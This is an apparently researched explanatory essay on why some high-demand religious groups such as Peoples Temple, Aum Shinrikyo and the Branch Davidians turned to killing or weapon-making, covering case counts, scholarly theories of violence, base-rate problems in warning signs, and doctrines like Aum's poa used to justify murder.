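# When high-demand groups turn to violence or weapon-making

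## What high-demand groups are and what forms their violence takes

A high-demand group asks its members for most of their time, money, social ties and obedience. Many are recent religions that gather around one living leader and expect the present world to end soon. Since the late 1960s, a handful of these groups have killed people. The best known is Peoples Temple, an American church, hundreds of whose members died in Guyana in 1978. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese movement whose members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, went furthest in making weapons. Most groups with comparable beliefs and leaders have killed nobody, so belief and leadership alone cannot explain why some did.

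Research on the subject relies on very few cases. Sarah Harvey (2025), in *Abuse in New Religious Movements*, lists a "big six": Peoples Temple, Aum Shinrikyo, Heaven's Gate, the Branch Davidians, the Order of the Solar Temple and, in Uganda, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God. Killing is a rare and extreme form of abuse, and Harvey thinks that the focus on suicide and homicide has led scholars to neglect more common harms. Inform, the British charity where Harvey works, collects information on minority religions, and its database flags about 200 movements for allegations of abuse. Harvey's definition of abuse covers physical, sexual, emotional, financial and spiritual abuse.

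### The terms

Newspapers call these groups cults. Most scholars of religion avoid the word because it presumes wrongdoing. Barker (2014) argues in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* that nobody can find out whether a movement commits murder or abuses children if the definition already assumes that it does. Scholars in the rival field of cultic studies, many of them psychologists and counsellors, keep the word because of its bad associations and apply it to any organisation that manipulates and coerces its members, including street gangs and terrorist organisations.

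Laycock (2024), in *A Cult by Any Other Name*, traces the phrase "high-demand group" to a 1972 book by Dean Kelley on why conservative churches were growing. By 1979 anti-cult campaigners had adopted it as a more persuasive substitute for "cult", and Laycock concludes that the two terms now mean the same thing, with the newer one lending prejudice an air of expertise. This criticism is fair when writers use the phrase to hint at danger, but weaker when they mean only that a group demands a lot of its members. Heavy demands are ordinary in monasteries and army boot camps, both of which Wessinger (2000), in *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, compares with new religions.

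A new religious movement is a recently founded religion outside the established churches. Barker defines a movement as new while most of its members are converts rather than people born into it. Converts tend to be more zealous than people who grew up in a faith, and they often draw a hard line between themselves and everyone else. Their movements also change faster than old churches do. Some new religious movements are high-demand groups, but many ask little of their members, and a high-demand group need not be religious. The Manson group, a commune around the former convict Charles Manson, is near the boundary between religious and non-religious groups. Barker mentions it alongside the Symbionese Liberation Army, the political band that kidnapped Patty Hearst in 1974.

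In this literature, a charismatic leader is someone whose followers believe that he or she receives special revelation from an unseen source, such as God, angels or extraterrestrials. Wessinger stresses that a claim to revelation has no effect unless other people accept it, and that other members tend to start reporting their own revelations, so the leader has to work to keep the position. Barker notes that no rule or tradition binds such a leader, who answers to nobody except perhaps God and can reverse course without warning.

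Barker also advises distinguishing between the movement, its leader and its ordinary members, since people often blame one for what another did. The distinction matters a great deal in cases of violence, because the planning is usually done by an inner circle, the few trusted members who know the leader's plans and carry them out. Ordinary members of Aum Shinrikyo did not make nerve gas, and most knew nothing about it. A defector is a member who leaves, especially one who then speaks or acts against the group. Wessinger notes that most people who join a new religion later leave it, and few of them turn against it.

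Millennialism is the belief that the present world will soon give way to a collective salvation for the faithful, on earth or in heaven. The name comes from the thousand-year kingdom in the Book of Revelation, but *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (Wessinger, 2024) also applies it to non-Christian groups such as al-Qaeda. Catastrophic millennialists expect the change to come through the destruction of the old world. Progressive millennialists expect people to build the new one by working to a divine or superhuman plan. Progressive millennialism can also be violent. Wessinger classes both the Khmer Rouge and Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about thirty million people starved, as progressive. Wessinger uses the phrase "ultimate concern", which goes back to the theologian Paul Tillich, for the goal that matters more to believers than anything else, sometimes more than their lives.

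Scholars divide the causes of violence into internal and external factors. Internal factors are features of the group itself, such as its doctrine, leader and isolation. External factors are pressures from police, courts, the press, former members and relatives. The encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements* places the Branch Davidian deaths nearest the external end of the range and those of Heaven's Gate, a small American religion that expected rescue by spacecraft, nearest the internal end. The distinction is blurry because defectors take inside knowledge to outside authorities, and a leader's fear of a raid is an internal factor even when a raid really is coming.

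Capability-building is the organised effort to acquire weapons or the skills to make them. It includes weapons that are never used, because some groups arm themselves without turning to violence. The Montana Freemen, for example, an armed group that rejected the authority of the US government, surrendered peacefully in 1996 after an 81-day standoff with the FBI.

### Four outcomes

"Violence" in this field covers at least four different things, and a cause that explains one may have little to do with another.

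In the collective death of members, people in the group die together or in waves, usually at a leader's direction. The term "mass suicide", which reporters tend to use for these deaths, is seldom accurate. At Jonestown, the Peoples Temple settlement in Guyana, 294 of the dead were under nineteen by Wessinger's count, and some victims were injected with the poison. San Diego State University's *What exactly happened on 18 November 1978?* points out that the children cannot have committed suicide, so the event must at least be called suicides and murders. A Kenyan court made a similar distinction in October 2026, when it convicted the preacher Paul Mackenzie, whose followers starved in Shakahola forest, and about 30 others of murdering 190 children and one adult, according to KSL's *Kenyan starvation cult leader convicted in deaths of nearly 200 children*. Heaven's Gate comes closest to plain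 suicide, although its members did not regard leaving their bodies as suicide.

Some groups kill or injure defectors or outsiders. Their motives vary. A group may kill a defector to stop them from revealing earlier crimes, but most of the people Manson's followers killed in August 1969 had never met their killers. In Oregon in 1984, members of the Rajneesh movement, who followed an Indian guru, contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella. The attack made 751 people ill but killed no one.

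In armed clashes with the state, unlike the other outcomes, both sides use force, and observers disagree about who attacked whom. Federal agents raided the Branch Davidians' home near Waco, Texas, on 28 February 1993 to serve an arrest warrant and search for illegal weapons. Wessinger calls the residents an "assaulted" group, meaning one that outsiders attack because they see it as a threat. Listing Waco only as violence by a religious group rejects that description without argument.

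The last outcome is weapon-making, whether or not the group uses the weapons. Unlike a shooting or a poisoned drink, it requires trained people, money, premises and months or years without interference. Aum Shinrikyo had all of these and produced sarin, the nerve agent its members released in Tokyo. The Rajneeshees needed only a bacterial culture and a small laboratory. Other groups have stockpiled rifles for an expected apocalypse and never attacked anyone.

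One group can produce several of these outcomes, sometimes within hours. Peoples Temple gunmen shot a US congressman, three journalists and a defector at an airstrip, and the mass poisoning at Jonestown followed the same day. Aum Shinrikyo killed members and opponents before it attacked the subway. The categories overlapped in the Solar Temple, a secretive order with members in Europe and Quebec. Former members were among the 53 people found dead in October 1994, and some of the 53 were murder victims. *Fragile millennial groups* argues that a group under strain may turn its violence inward on members and dissidents, outward on perceived enemies, or both.

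The Branch Davidians are the hardest to classify. Wessinger thinks they probably changed category in the last eighteen minutes before fire took hold of their building on 19 April 1993. Until then they were under assault. On this reading, they then became what Wessinger calls a "fragile" group, one that resorts to violence to keep its ultimate concern from failing, and chose a death by fire that their prophets had foretold. This reading requires that people inside lit the fires on purpose, which scholars still debate.

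### The main cases

The table covers nine groups, with the most defensible count for each.

| Group | Date | Place | Dead or injured | Form of violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manson group | July–August 1969 | Los Angeles area, California | 9 dead, 7 of them on two nights in August | Killing of outsiders |
| Peoples Temple | 18 November 1978 | Jonestown, Port Kaituma and Georgetown, Guyana | 918 dead, 10 wounded | Killing of a defector and outsiders; collective death |
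| Rajneeshees | September–October 1984 | The Dalles, Oregon | 751 ill, none dead | Weapon-making with use, against outsiders |
| Branch Davidians | 28 February–19 April 1993 | Near Waco, Texas | 4 federal agents and 80 to 82 Davidians dead | Armed clash with the state; possibly collective death |
| Order of the Solar Temple | October 1994, December 1995, March 1997 | Switzerland, Quebec and France | 74 dead (53, 16 and 5) | Collective death, part murder and part suicide |
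| Aum Shinrikyo | 20 March 1995, with earlier murders | Tokyo and elsewhere in Japan | At least 12 dead and over 5,000 injured on the subway; other victims before | Killing of members and opponents; weapon-making with use |
| Heaven's Gate | March 1997 | Near San Diego, California | 39 dead, with 2 later suicides | Collective death |
| Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God | 2000 | Uganda | Roughly 750 to 780 dead | Collective death, largely or wholly murder |
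| Good News International Church (Shakahola) | 2021–2023 | Shakahola forest, Kenya | Over 400 dead | Collective death by starvation |

Several of these numbers vary between accounts, usually for mundane reasons. For Peoples Temple, San Diego State University's *How many people died on November 18?* divides the 918 deaths into 909 at Jonestown, five at the Port Kaituma airstrip and four at the church's house in Georgetown. All but two of the dead at Jonestown died of cyanide; Jim Jones, the leader, and one other member died of gunshot wounds. Many books give the total as 914. San Diego State University's *Why are there differences in the final death toll* explains that 914 is the number of Temple members who died and, by coincidence, the number of bodies the US military removed from Jonestown and the airstrip.

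Counts of the deaths at Waco have changed over time. Wessinger's 2000 book lists 74 deaths in the fire, and Wessinger's 2024 essay lists 76 (47 adults, seven teenagers and 22 younger children). Six Davidians had already died on the day of the raid, which brings the group's total to between 80 and 82. That range excludes the four agents who died, who are included in some totals but not others.

Wessinger's three figures for the Solar Temple deaths add up to 74, and Wessinger dates the second set of deaths to the winter solstice of 1995. *New Religious Movements* gives a total of 75 and dates the second set to 1996. Barker dates the Manson murders to 1967, two years too early.

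The number of people Aum Shinrikyo killed depends on which deaths are counted. In 2000, Wessinger put the deaths from the subway attack at 12, and later counts are slightly higher because some of the injured died afterwards. *New Religious Movements* adds 31 murdered members and opponents. That is more than anyone proved in court, since Japanese judges convicted the leader, Shoko Asahara, over 27 deaths in all, including those from the subway attack.

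The Ugandan figures are the least certain in the table. Barker writes that the leaders murdered well over 750 members. *New Religious Movements* puts the deaths at about 780, says some may have been suicides, and notes that nobody investigated them systematically.

Shakahola is the newest case, and its death toll is still before the courts. Harvey puts the dead at over 400 and expects scholars to add the case to the big six. The convictions cover fewer deaths, with 191 counted as murder and 123 as manslaughter in a separate verdict of November 2026. Inquisitr's *Kenyan court convicts Paul Mackenzie of manslaughter in 123 deaths* (2026) repeats an unconfirmed report that the court acquitted Mackenzie in 115 further deaths. If that is right, the three groups total 429, consistent with Harvey's figure. The New Statesman's *Paul Mackenzie convicted of manslaughter of 123 Shakahola followers*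 (2026) dates the deaths from January 2021 to September 2023. The later date falls months after the starvation became public in spring 2023, so it may reflect the wording of the charges more than the date of the last death. Mackenzie's lawyer has promised to challenge the manslaughter conviction. Prosecutors have signalled an appeal after the court acquitted 60 other accused, according to The Standard's *Mackenzie guilty of 123 manslaughter deaths*.

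## How rare the violence is and what sets violent groups apart

Scholars agree that very few new religious movements kill anyone, but nobody has taken a proper census. The usual estimate is that roughly one group in a hundred has been involved in multiple deaths. The true share could be several times higher or lower, depending on what counts as a group and as violence.

### Counting groups and killings

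*New Religious Movements* reports that the United States has over 2,000 religious groups, half of them founded since 1960, and that fewer than two dozen groups have been involved in multiple homicides or suicides since the 1970s. Twenty-four out of 2,000 is 1.2%.

That percentage is rough because the 2,000 includes old churches and leaves out dissolved groups, and the entry gives no region for the two dozen violent groups. If all of the violent groups were American and founded since 1960, the share would be 2.4%. If they came from all over the world, it would be below 1%, since Europe may have another 2,000 groups and Japan between 800 and a few thousand.

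The sociologist David Bromley and the historian of religion J. Gordon Melton edited the standard collection on the subject, *Cults, Religion, and Violence* (2002). Its opening chapter, "Violence and Religion in Perspective", lists six benchmark cases, from the Manson group to Heaven's Gate, and adds three groups that went some way towards collective violence: the Rajneeshees, the Church Universal and Triumphant, and a white supremacist group called The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord. Together, these make up "only a tiny proportion" of religious groups. In another chapter, Melton and Bromley count about twenty newer religions involved in multiple homicide or suicide late in the twentieth century, but they do not name them, which makes the count hard to check or update.

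Inform has the largest database. Hippert and Harvey, in *Factsheet*, mention more than 5,000 files and say that the vast majority of new religions have had no violence that made headlines. *Inform* (Newcombe and Harvey, 2021) reports that the database had 5,112 entries in November 2020, but only 2,372 were minority religions and their affiliates. The rest included 1,468 organisations and 244 groups that monitor cults. The roughly 200 movements that Harvey found flagged for abuse would be about 8% of the 2,372, if all of them fall in that category. But the flags are for allegations of all kinds of abuse, many of them from the media, so the figure does not measure how common killings are.

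All these counts probably miss cases of violence. A rule that requires several deaths excludes single murders, failed attacks, weapon-making and the Rajneeshees' salmonella attack. Scholars in cultic studies object to the rule for this reason and would also count beatings, sexual assault and the denial of medical care. Secrecy hides other crimes. Aum Shinrikyo had been killing people for years before the subway attack, but a survey in 1993 would have listed it as peaceful.

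If four violent groups had gone unnoticed for every one on record, the American total would rise from 24 to 120, and 94% of the 2,000 groups would still be peaceful. Undercounting on that scale would be a bigger problem for comparisons between violent and peaceful groups, because some violent groups would be counted as peaceful.

Publicity makes violence by these groups seem more common than it is. Journalists are more likely to mention a killer's religion when it is unusual, and they report rumours of coming violence more readily than they report that none occurred. Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group in Texas, and Concerned Christians, a Colorado group that Israel expelled in 1999, both attracted predictions of mass suicide, but neither group carried one out.

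### What a warning sign is worth

Because so few groups turn violent, a warning sign can be common among violent groups and still flag mostly peaceful ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 groups out of 2,000 turn violent, and that some trait, perhaps a leader who claims to be divine, is present in 90% of the violent groups and 20% of the peaceful ones. An official who flagged every group with the trait would flag 9 violent groups and 398 peaceful ones, so only about 2% of the flagged groups would be violent.

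The trait is still informative, since a group that has it has a 2.2% chance of violence, compared with 0.5% for all groups and about 0.06% for groups without it. That might justify reading a group's publications, but it would hardly justify a raid. For half of the flagged groups to be violent, the trait would have to be present in only 9 of the peaceful groups, or fewer than one in 200, and all of the familiar traits are far more common than that.

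Combining traits helps if they are independent. Three such traits, each as good as this one, would together flag about 7 violent groups and 16 peaceful ones, so nearly a third of the flagged groups would be violent. But the usual traits tend to occur together. A leader with absolute authority can move everyone to a remote commune, and isolation there strengthens the leader's authority. Once we know that a leader has absolute authority, learning that the group is isolated therefore adds less information than the calculation assumes.

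### Wessinger's three types

Wessinger sorts millennial groups involved in violence by who starts it and why. She calls a group assaulted if outsiders attack it, fragile if it turns to violence under strain, and revolutionary if it believes it must use violence to bring about the new world.

A group becomes fragile in steps. It commits to a goal it cannot reach, or to a prophecy that fails. Members start to doubt and leave, and the leader demands more of those who stay. Criticism or an investigation that a stable group could survive now threatens everything the members gave up their old lives for, and they start to see killing or dying as a way to save it. Massimo Introvigne and Jean-François Mayer applied this account to the Solar Temple. According to Bromley and Melton's summary of their chapter, Introvigne and Mayer trace the deaths to a combination of apocalyptic ideology, perceived opposition,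 internal dissent and crumbling authority.

The typology is good at distinguishing violent groups from each other. Peoples Temple and the Khmer Rouge killed for quite different reasons, and a theory that lumps them together will explain neither. The typology is less useful for telling violent groups from peaceful ones. Prophecies fail and members leave in many religions, so there must be many fragile groups that never hurt anyone. Observers may also be unable to tell a group's type until the violence is over, and scholars still disagree about which type fits Waco.

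### Bromley's "dramatic denouement"

Bromley looks at the conflict between a movement and its opponents, not at the movement alone. The conflict can pass through four stages. In latent tension, the movement and the surrounding society rest on incompatible principles but may have little to do with each other. In nascent conflict, each side finds the other "troublesome", but neither has organised for a fight. In intensified conflict, both sides recruit allies, harden their positions and come to see the other as "dangerous". In the last stage, which Bromley calls a dramatic denouement, one or both sides see the other as "subversive", decide that they cannot coexist with it, and attempt a final reckoning.

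Threats, public insults and radicalisation within either side drive the parties apart, as do secrecy and the loss of go-betweens who could have carried messages or proposed a compromise. Either the movement or its opponents can start the final reckoning, in which the movement can choose "exodus", a collective departure that may mean suicide, or "battle".

At every earlier stage, either party can compromise or retreat, and Bromley thinks most conflicts end this way. The record supports this. The Church Universal and Triumphant negotiated an end to a growing dispute with US federal authorities, and The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord surrendered. *New Religious Movements* describes many cases in which outsiders abducted or attacked members of new religions, and almost all of the movements responded by going to court.

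The model explains why one group can live for decades beside neighbours who dislike it while another ends in a siege. It is limited as a forecasting tool because its last stage already includes the violence. Intensified conflict, an earlier stage, would be a usable warning if someone counted all the groups that reached it and worked out how many went further, but Bromley developed the model from five groups that did go further. *Violence and new religions* (Cimino, 2002) reports Bromley's view that objective measures predict violence poorly, because violence depends on whether the group perceives an assault.

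### Robbins on volatility

Thomas Robbins, another sociologist, argues that the usual explanations for why a movement becomes volatile are too broad to be much help. Many groups have apocalyptic beliefs or "totalistic" organisation, meaning control over the whole of members' lives, so he identifies the riskier kinds of each. The riskier kind of apocalyptic belief is catastrophic millennialism, which divides the world sharply into good and evil and holds that the existing order is wicked and rapidly getting worse. The riskier kind of organisation binds members through irreversible acts and shared risks. It has stopped seeking converts, which cuts off a source of outside contact, and it suppresses bad news. Its leader keeps manufacturing crises and hears no criticism.

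These details are more useful than "charismatic leader" or "believes in the apocalypse" because an observer could look for them before any violence occurs. But Robbins (2002), in *Sources of Volatility in Religious Movements*, does not claim to be able to identify the next violent group. Robbins concludes that the familiar features may be necessary for the most spectacular violence but are not sufficient. Many peaceful movements share them, and some share the same combinations.

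Dawson (2009), in *The Study of New Religious Movements and the Process of Radicalization*, takes much the same view of apocalyptic belief and charismatic leadership. Dawson looks for the missing factor in leaders' mishandling of legitimacy crises, and wants researchers to study the whole process of radicalisation instead of compiling more lists of indicators.

### The "standard model" and Lewis's objection

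The religion scholar James R. Lewis calls the combination of these ideas the "standard model". Internal factors make a group suspicious of outsiders, and external pressure gives it grounds for suspicion. Each then intensifies the other, in a cycle that can begin on either side. For example, a group withdraws from its neighbours, and relatives and officials take the withdrawal as a sign of danger. They investigate, and the group treats the investigation as proof of persecution and withdraws further or buys guns.

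Scholars who accept this outline still disagree about which factors matter most. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter finds four conditions in the violent cases: isolation, a grandiose and paranoid leader, absolute control over members, and government mismanagement, by which he means that officials failed to stop illegal activity early. John Hall, Philip Schuyler and Sylvaine Trinh emphasize opponents, officials and reporters who combine against a movement. They describe two outcomes, a "warring apocalypse" in which the conflict escalates, and a "mystical apocalypse" in which the group escapes its opponents through collective suicide. An official who followed Galanter would intervene sooner, while one who followed Hall and colleagues would worry that intervening could make things worse. All four of Galanter's cases are among the five that Hall and colleagues use, so the cases alone cannot settle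 which advice is right.

Lewis objects that the standard model does not predict anything. For three years in the early 1970s, Lewis was a local leader in the Healthy, Happy, Holy Organization, a yoga movement with a charismatic leader, a belief in a coming new age and a way of life that kept members apart from the surrounding culture. Yet it never became a case of mass killing. Lewis proposes to rearrange the model's factors, add several new ones and limit the model to group suicide, which the revised version appears able to predict.

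Limiting the model to one outcome is sensible because the outcomes differ so much. The claim about prediction is much weaker, because there have been only a few mass suicides and anyone who knows how they ended can find a set of factors that fits them. To support that claim, the revised model would have to identify a future case without also flagging dozens of harmless groups.

### A test with peaceful groups included

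In *Triggers of Violence in New Religious Movements*, Taylor and Struve (2012), two US Air Force officers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, tried to build a tool that governments could use. They scored 52 groups from two university databases, 44 nonviolent and 8 violent. The violent groups were Aum Shinrikyo, the Branch Davidians, Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate, the Solar Temple, the Ugandan movement, MOVE (a black liberation group in Philadelphia) and the Nation of Yahweh (a black Hebrew movement in Miami).

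Taylor and Struve scored each group from 0 to 5 on ten attributes taken from earlier writing about violent groups. They based the scale on Aum Shinrikyo, the Branch Davidians, Peoples Temple and, as a peaceful example, the Church of Scientology. Software then measured the similarity between every pair of groups and linked the pairs above a chosen threshold. In one version, all eight violent groups fell into a cluster with seven peaceful ones. In another, which ignored scores below 2, seven violent groups clustered with six peaceful ones (or seven, judging by the attribute counts). MOVE dropped out of the cluster because it had no apocalyptic teaching and let members come and go.

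The table gives the average scores for all 52 groups, followed by the number of groups with each attribute in the smaller cluster.

| Attribute | Average, violent | Average, peaceful | Violent groups in cluster | Peaceful groups in cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic denouement | 4.0 | 0.1 | 7 | 1 |
| Strict rules and high commitment | 3.9 | 0.9 | 7 | 7 |
| Apocalyptic teaching | 3.8 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
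| Isolation | 3.6 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Supernaturalism | 4.1 | 1.8 | 7 | 7 |
| Group fragility | 2.9 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Charismatic leader | 4.3 | 2.0 | 6 | 7 |
| Absolute authority | 3.1 | 1.2 | 5 | 3 |
| Repression by the state | 1.8 | 0.9 | 4 | 5 |
| New teachings | 3.0 | 2.3 | 7 | 5 |

Taylor and Struve's data do not support their conclusion that a new movement whose scores place it in the cluster has a 50% or greater chance of turning violent. Violent groups made up 15% of their sample, many times their share of real groups. The smaller cluster contained seven of the eight violent groups and six or seven of the 44 peaceful ones. At the same rates, a cluster drawn from the invented population of 2,000 groups would contain about 9 violent groups and around 300 peaceful ones, so about 3% of it would be violent. Even with 24 violent groups in the 2,000, the figure would be only 6 or 7%.

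The scoring also has problems. The best predictor, "dramatic denouement", means that a group feels cornered and acts out violently, so its score already includes the violence it is meant to predict. The scorers knew how each case had ended, and they call the subjective scores the biggest limitation of their study. They also chose the similarity thresholds after seeing the results for several. State repression did not differ significantly between violent and peaceful groups, but this is weak evidence against the external theories, because the study gave the Branch Davidians 2 for repression and Scientology 4. Those scores are hard to defend given that the Davidians died at the end of an FBI siege. Taylor and Struve also class Synanon, a Californian drug-rehabilitation commune, as non-violent, although two of its members put a rattlesnake in a lawyer's mailbox in 1978. The sample omits the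 Rajneeshees and the Manson group.

The cluster columns in the thesis compare violent groups with the peaceful groups that most resemble them. Most of the differences shrink or disappear in this comparison, which is about what Robbins would expect. Charismatic leaders and strict rules are as common in the peaceful groups as in the violent ones. Isolation, apocalyptic teaching and absolute authority are still somewhat more common in the violent groups, but with so few groups a gap of two could easily be chance.

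### What a proper comparison would need

Despite its faults, the thesis includes peaceful groups, while most of the theories come from studying violent ones. Hall and colleagues used the same five cases as Bromley, which are Harvey's "big six" without the Ugandan movement. A collection Lewis edited in 2011 has a part called "The 'Big Five' (Plus One)", but it also covers less famous cases, such as a murder in the Swedish village of Knutby.

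Studying only violent groups is what statisticians call selection on the outcome. Close study of one such group can show how its violence came about, but without nonviolent groups for comparison it cannot show what sets violent groups apart. All five groups had charismatic leaders, but so do many new religions that have never hurt anyone.

A study of only violent groups can test whether a condition is necessary for violence, since one violent group without it would refute the claim. But the test works only if the groups weren't chosen because they had the condition. Scholars of new religions study movements with prophets and unusual beliefs, while violent groups without them tend to appear in books about gangs or terrorism. MOVE had no apocalyptic teaching, which counts against the idea that such teaching is necessary for every kind of violence. Robbins, however, claims it is necessary only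 for the more spectacular kinds.

The famous cases are also not independent of each other. Bromley and Melton note that earlier incidents affected later ones and how people reacted to them. For example, fear of another Jonestown shaped the government's view of the Branch Davidians. The cases are famous partly because they are well documented. Bromley and Melton leave the Ugandan movement out of their main analysis for lack of information, although its death toll was second only to that of Peoples Temple among the cases they mention. But they warn readers not to treat the famous cases as templates, and see them as the extreme end of a range of ordinary conflicts. Problems arise when officials turn theories based on these cases into checklists.

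A better study would define its population of groups and what counts as violence in advance, with separate categories for single killings, failed attacks and weapon-making. The cleanest design would follow the whole population forward in time, but violence is too rare for that to work well. Inform tags 213 movements as significantly millennialist, and at a rate of 1.2% only two or three would ever turn violent. A more practical design would match each known violent group with perhaps four peaceful groups of similar age, size and belief. The best matches would be groups that came close to violence, including those that armed themselves but never attacked.

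The people scoring the groups should not know which ones turned violent, and they should use only documents from before the violence. Hiding the outcome would be difficult for Jonestown, because it is so well known, but easier for obscure groups. Two dozen violent groups would be enough to test two or three traits with any confidence, but not ten. The researchers would also need to adjust their results to the real base rate of violence and check them against groups not used to build the model.

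## Doctrines that present killing as right or merciful

Many peaceful groups expect the world to end soon. Probably far fewer teach that their members may kill, although nobody has counted them. Nearly all religions forbid murder, so people who kill for a religious group usually have some explanation of why the ban does not apply to their victim.

A group may teach that killing benefits the victim, because death now will spare them something worse in the next life. It may also teach that God or karma has already condemned the victim, so the killer merely carries out the sentence, or that some people are agents of evil to whom members have no moral obligations. Aum Shinrikyo used all three justifications. Nobody can test them, since nobody can find out, for example, whether a murdered man had a better rebirth. In Aum, as in Ervil LeBaron's polygamist church, only the leader could decide whom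 they applied to. A member who doubted an order to kill had no way to check it, because the order rested on the leader's claim to see what others could not.

Aum's doctrine of poa and LeBaron's doctrine of blood atonement were about killing other people. Other doctrines concerned the believers' own deaths, such as Jim Jones's "revolutionary suicide" or the Heaven's Gate belief in a passage to a higher world.

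### Poa

Poa is a Tibetan Buddhist term for moving a person's consciousness to a better state at death. Rites with a similar purpose are an ordinary part of Japanese funerals. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, at first performed poa for dead members and, at members' request, for their dead relatives.

Asahara later extended the idea to the living. He taught that bad deeds produce bad karma, which can condemn a person to ages in the Buddhist hells. Someone about to do great harm, for example by obstructing Aum's mission to save the world, would therefore also harm themselves terribly. An enlightened person could foresee this and guide the soul to a better rebirth. Having the wrongdoer killed in time would spare them the hells, so the killing counted as a kindness.

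The argument sets no obvious limit on who may be killed. Aum called people who rejected its message "enemies of the truth" and taught that ordinary life in the material world was enough to send a person to hell. The reasoning for killing a member who wanted to go to the police therefore applied equally to a stranger on a train.

*In the Wake of Aum* (Shimazono, 1995) connects poa with "Tantra Vajrayana", Asahara's name from 1989 for what he presented as the highest form of Buddhism. It combined absolute devotion to the guru with secrecy, a belief in vast differences between people's spiritual levels, and even deliberate evil acts. Shimazono, a scholar of religion writing soon after the subway attack, could only suspect that Aum had secretly taught murder as a good deed, but he was right. The World Religions and Spirituality Project describes a training manual for senior disciples, a collection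 of 57 of Asahara's lectures, which argues that Aum may kill enemies who stand in the way of truth.

### The killing before the sermon

Asahara's early talks upheld the Buddhist rule against killing, according to *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study that draws on interviews with imprisoned members. But in mid-1988 he hit his wife fifty times with a cane and shut her in a dark room for seven weeks because she refused to join. She later said he had been right to force her. So Aum already had the idea that a guru may hurt people for their own good, though this is much less extreme than killing them.

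That autumn a member died during ascetic training, and the leaders hid the death. In February 1989 members strangled Shuji Taguchi, who knew about the cover-up and wanted to leave. On 7 April Asahara preached that an enlightened person may kill someone who is accumulating bad karma, to protect that person's next life. Danzig and colleagues read the sermon as an attempt to justify the murder.

The dates support them, but a sermon shows only that a teaching had begun by then, and Asahara may have told the killers something similar in private two months earlier. But the leaders had a plain motive in February, since Taguchi could have reported them to the police. The World Religions and Spirituality Project also reports that the crisis over Taguchi changed the meaning of poa, which until then had been a rite for the dead.

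For later murders, the justification came before the killing. In November 1989 Asahara used the word poa when he ordered the death of Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families and planned to publicise what he had found out about Aum. The killers also murdered Sakamoto's wife and one-year-old son. Asahara told the killers that they had done the family good and that all three would be reborn in a higher world.

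Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor, said he felt elated when Asahara chose him for the Sakamoto murder. According to a 2015 article in Fair Observer, he took the order as proof that he had reached a spiritual level from which he could save others. Interviewed in prison about twenty years later, Nakagawa told Danzig and colleagues that the murders had left him nervous and depressed. The doctrine may have helped him accept the order without protecting him from the distress of carrying it out. Danzig and colleagues also mention a report that some of the planners saw the murder as a way to show loyalty and gain promotion.

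*Impact and Ramifications* (Baffelli and Reader, 2012) cites books by two other convicted members, Ikuo Hayashi and Kiyohide Hayakawa, as evidence that the killers sincerely thought they were saving people. Men convicted of murder have reasons to present themselves as misguided believers, but both had renounced Aum by the time they wrote, and their accounts agree with Nakagawa's. The followers could also have been sincere even if their leader was acting out of calculation, since he needed Taguchi and Sakamoto silenced regardless of whether killing them improved their rebirths.

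### From preventing the apocalypse to starting it

Aum's teaching about the end of the world changed over the same years. In 1987 Asahara taught that Aum could prevent a catastrophe by producing 30,000 enlightened people who had renounced the world. Aum planned a network of self-sufficient communes, called Lotus Villages, to help turn Japan, and later the world, into a holy land.

Aum was far short of the target of 30,000. Danzig and colleagues put the number of monks and nuns at 30 at the end of 1987, 117 a year later and 390 at the end of 1989, or 1.3% of the target. Asahara began to teach that most people could not be saved. Shimazono found a passage in the second of two books on the apocalypse published in 1989, saying that enough enlightened people could have limited the deaths to a quarter of humanity, but that it was already too late. The aim was now survival, although Asahara still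 thought Aum could help some outsiders survive.

Sources differ on when Aum gave up on outsiders. Danzig and colleagues date the change to the opening of a commune near Mount Fuji in August 1988, before anyone had died. The World Religions and Spirituality Project dates it to a seminar on the island of Ishigaki in April 1990, after several murders. If Danzig and colleagues are right, Aum's contempt for outsiders was not just a by-product of its crimes.

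In the third version of the teaching, Aum would fight. Danzig and colleagues report that as early as 1989 Asahara decided to hasten Armageddon instead of waiting to become its victim, and told a senior disciple to prepare to turn the religion into an army. He put the plan aside to run for parliament, reasoning that a defeat would be a sign from heaven to go ahead with the destruction. In February 1990 he won 1,783 of about 500,000 votes in his district, and the party's 24 other candidates also lost. That spring, members tried to spread botulinum toxin in Tokyo.

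Aum's publications gave a much milder impression. A published talk by Asahara in May 1990 dealt with shelters where members could survive nuclear, bacterial or chemical attack. Shimazono, who worked from such texts, describes 1991 and most of 1992 as fairly calm and does not find "survival through combat" until about 1994. By then some members had been trying to make weapons for four years. The account of the 1989 decision may be too neat, since Danzig and colleagues warn that their informants sometimes misremembered. But the attempted attacks of 1990 show that the inner circle had turned to violence well before the published doctrine reflected it.

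Asahara also kept bringing the date of the final war forward, from 1999 to 1997 and then to 1995. Shimazono suggests that the leaders returned to apocalyptic prophecy in late 1992 in the hope of reviving enthusiasm, because people were leaving the communes and few were replacing them. He calls this largely conjecture.

### LeBaron and blood atonement

Ervil LeBaron came from a family of Mormon fundamentalists, who continued to practice polygamy after the main Mormon church abandoned it. He belonged to a church in Mexico led by his brother Joel. According to MEL Magazine, the brothers fell out, Joel expelled Ervil, and in 1971 Ervil founded the Church of the Lamb of God in San Diego. He announced that he was a prophet and that Joel's followers should join him.

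LeBaron drew on an idea more than a century old. In an 1856 sermon, the Mormon leader Brigham Young taught that the death of Jesus does not atone for certain sins, and that only the sinner's own blood can. As with poa, the person who dies is supposed to benefit. Young mentioned men who had come to him and offered their lives, but LeBaron's victims did not offer theirs. The Mormon church rejects the doctrine today. *Blood Flows in Utah*, which reproduces the sermon, comes from Utah Lighthouse Ministry, a critic of the church.

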